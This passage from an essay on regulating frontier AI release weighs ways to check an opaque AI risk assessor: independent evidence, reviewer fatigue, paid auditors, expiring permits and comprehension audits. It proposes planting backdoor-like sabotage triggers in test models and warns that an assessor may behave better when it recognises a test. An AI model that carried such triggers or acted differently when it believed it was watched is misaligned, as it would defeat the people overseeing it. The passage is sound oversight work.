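Dykstra accepts AI-produced evidence as long as people can inspect it independently. He objects to AI certification, where people accept a claim because it came from an AI system. A prompt that makes the new model attack a hospital counts as evidence because people can try it themselves. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is certification because it comes with no explanation. He adds that a second model with the same prompts, tools, data and incentives would not be an independent check.

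Dykstra also suggests measuring how quickly an organisation notices that its evidence is out of date. An auditor could quietly change one of a model's permissions and time how long the regulator takes to realise that the permit no longer applies. He has not tried this, and he describes his proposal as a framework with open questions about measurement.

### Reviewers who approve by routine

Both proposals rely on people to check what AI produces, and people are often bad at it. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight required. He argued that such policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do.

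*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. People also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching for tools in pictures resembling luggage scans missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has seen an assessor clear 300 safe systems is similarly looking for a rare mistake.

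The volume of material to review adds to the problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the share of changes reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use, but reviewers' comments per line on these changes fell to 46% of their earlier level. Where there were signs of AI use, comments per line fell to 36%. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so comments per line would have fallen by about this much if reviewers had written as many comments as before, though better code could also explain the fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review exists only in name once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle.

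*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and have someone audit a sample of their agreements. The directors in the invented case could write down the highest risk they would accept before seeing the assessor's figure. They still could not form their own view of the derivation, so their time would be better spent on evidence they can check. There is little field evidence on what works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments use artificial tasks and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

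### Paying people to refute the case

The regulator could hire independent investigators and reward them for finding mistakes in the safety case. One reproducible attack could defeat it.

Auditors' reports depend partly on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got auditors who were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that other people would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

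Independent auditors would be harder to find for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and limits on what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit. But it also notes that experts are scarce and that many of them own shares in the developers.

If the investigators find nothing, the value of that result depends on how good they are at finding flaws. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw. If the investigators would find 80% of such flaws, a failed search reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. If they would find only 20%, it reduces the chance to about 8%. The auditors in Gujarat could repeat a pollution reading to see who was right, but nobody can directly measure how many flaws a search has missed.

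### Planting faults for the assessor to find

People can measure how many faults an assessor misses by planting the faults themselves. Airports test security staff this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. To test an AI assessor, engineers could plant a known danger in some models, such as a hidden phrase that makes the model sabotage code, and mix these with unaltered models. Anyone could then count the assessor's misses and false alarms without following its reasoning.

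Suppose the assessor finds all 60 faults in such a test. By the rule of three, it probably misses no more than 1 in 20 faults of that kind. If 1 in 50 of the models that developers submit has a dangerous flaw, the share of cleared models with one would be roughly

1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

The board would then have an argument for the assessor's figure that people could follow from start to finish. Sixty planted faults could support that figure better than 300 clean records, because each one is a test the assessor could fail.

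The argument depends on a reliable estimate of how many submitted models are dangerous, and on real flaws being as easy to find as planted ones. If the assessor misses 30% of real flaws, about 6 in 1,000 cleared models would have one. Engineers can plant only the dangers they can imagine, and an assessor that recognises the test might work harder on it than on a real case. The engineers would therefore have to keep inventing faults and hide them among ordinary work.

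### Permits that expire

A regulator could let a few customers use the model first, extend access in stages, and set an expiry date for the permit. Dykstra recommends such limits for actions that are hard to reverse. He adds that the acceptance of an unknown can have an expiry date too, since a gap that people tolerate in an emergency may be unacceptable a year later.

Drug regulators have used both temporary and open-ended approvals. A conditional approval in the European Union lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on the condition that the company ran another trial. The trial showed in 2019 that the drug did not work, but the agency did not manage to withdraw it until 2023. If a permit expires automatically, the developer has to argue for keeping the product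 in use, and delay no longer keeps it on the market.

For the new model, a three-month permit would limit the risk the public bears before the next review. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the expected loss over three months is about $500 million. But the regulator would learn almost nothing from three months without such a loss, because at that level of risk there is a 99.75% chance of getting through them without one. The regulator would have to watch for more common signs of trouble, such as attempts by the model to get round its safeguards.

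Staged release works badly if the worst failure comes first, or if nobody can undo the release. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Similarly, the RobotCorp team found that suspending the coding agent would not remove faulty code from robots that customers already had.

### Reasons, objections and acceptable risk

Green wants to shift most of the burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to use the algorithm. For example, a regulator that promised to have its staff check the assessor's estimates would first have to show that the staff could catch a wrong one.

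*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The regulator could publish these details with its register before the model's release, so that nobody could invent better reasons after an incident. Some details would help attackers, which limits what the regulator could publish, and publication cannot make up for a reason the regulator does not have.

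People who would bear the losses could have a right to contest the published reasons. To make that right useful, the regulator could notify them reliably, pay for experts to help them, run the assessor on scenarios they propose, and answer their objections in writing. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. They could appeal, but many never saw the notice because the state had sent it to online accounts they no longer used. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated accusations and found that 93% were wrong. Even with good notice and expert help, people could challenge only the evidence they understand, and many future victims would not know that the permit concerned them.

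Citizens' panels could help decide how much risk is acceptable, though they could not judge whether an assessor's risk figure was right. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the health service should pay for, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002 to advise on value judgements. The advice was not binding, and the institute declined to adopt a rule, favoured by most members, for spending more to save people in immediate danger. A panel on AI could decide, for example, whether losses that a developer cannot pay for should count double. The panel should decide before it hears the assessor's figure, so that the figure does not influence its judgement.

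### Refusing by default

Under a default of refusal, the regulator would reject any application that depended on a gap in understanding, unless someone had closed the gap or given good grounds to accept it. This would put the register into effect and, like the nuclear industry's intelligent customer rule, give developers no reason to prefer opaque evidence. The default should apply to the evidence, not to the whole model, so a developer could still get a permit by arguing from the clean records, limiting the release, or testing the assessor on planted faults.

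The rule does not specify how much evidence is enough, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also treats reliable and unreliable assessors alike until someone has tested them, so people could suffer harm that a reliable assessor would have prevented.

### Paperwork and delay

The most obvious objection is that companies will turn these procedures into paperwork. Bloomfield worries that automation "merely industrializes persuasive paperwork", and an AI system could easily draft a Personal Understanding Statement for a director to sign. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) warns that an examiner may mistake rehearsed answers for understanding, and that understanding does not by itself give anyone legitimate authority or settle who is liable.

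Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination that would be harder to fake. Independent auditors would choose a piece of a company's research and question the people responsible for it at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer. If they failed, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work until they had filled the gap. To prevent scapegoating, the company could not punish individuals for failing. Auditors could examine a random sample of projects rather than all of them. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, though at a failure rate of 5% it would take 90.

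Auditors could examine directors in the same way, using the tests that Barrett and colleagues designed. But no company has tried comprehension audits yet, and under the proposal staff would not have to explain why AI models behave as they do. An auditor who treated the assessor's reasoning as ordinary model behaviour might pass a team that could not explain its most important number. A board's examination would need a stricter rule that an unexplained number cannot support the approval.

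The other main objection is that delay has costs. If the model would bring $1 billion of benefits a year, three months of extra testing costs the public $250 million. Compared with immediate release, that is worthwhile only if the testing reduces the chance of a $200 billion incident by at least

$250 million ÷ $200 billion = 1/800

If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, no amount of testing could achieve that reduction. If the true risk is 1%, the testing would have to remove only an eighth of it. A board confident in the assessor will therefore see the delay as a waste, while one that trusts only the clean records will see it as worthwhile. A developer racing a competitor is likely to choose the more convenient view, which is why Bodkin and colleagues think outside mandates that bind every developer would best protect their audits.

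Barrett and colleagues require a decision-maker to understand what would be lost by delaying. In one register from the RobotCorp trial, the author wrote that they did not understand this loss at all and that the decision depended on it. Under the method's rule, this was as good a reason to withhold a decision as an unexplained risk. The team saved effort by dropping any line of argument as soon as it met a serious objection. A regulator could also save effort by first checking whether the permit depends on the opaque estimate at all.
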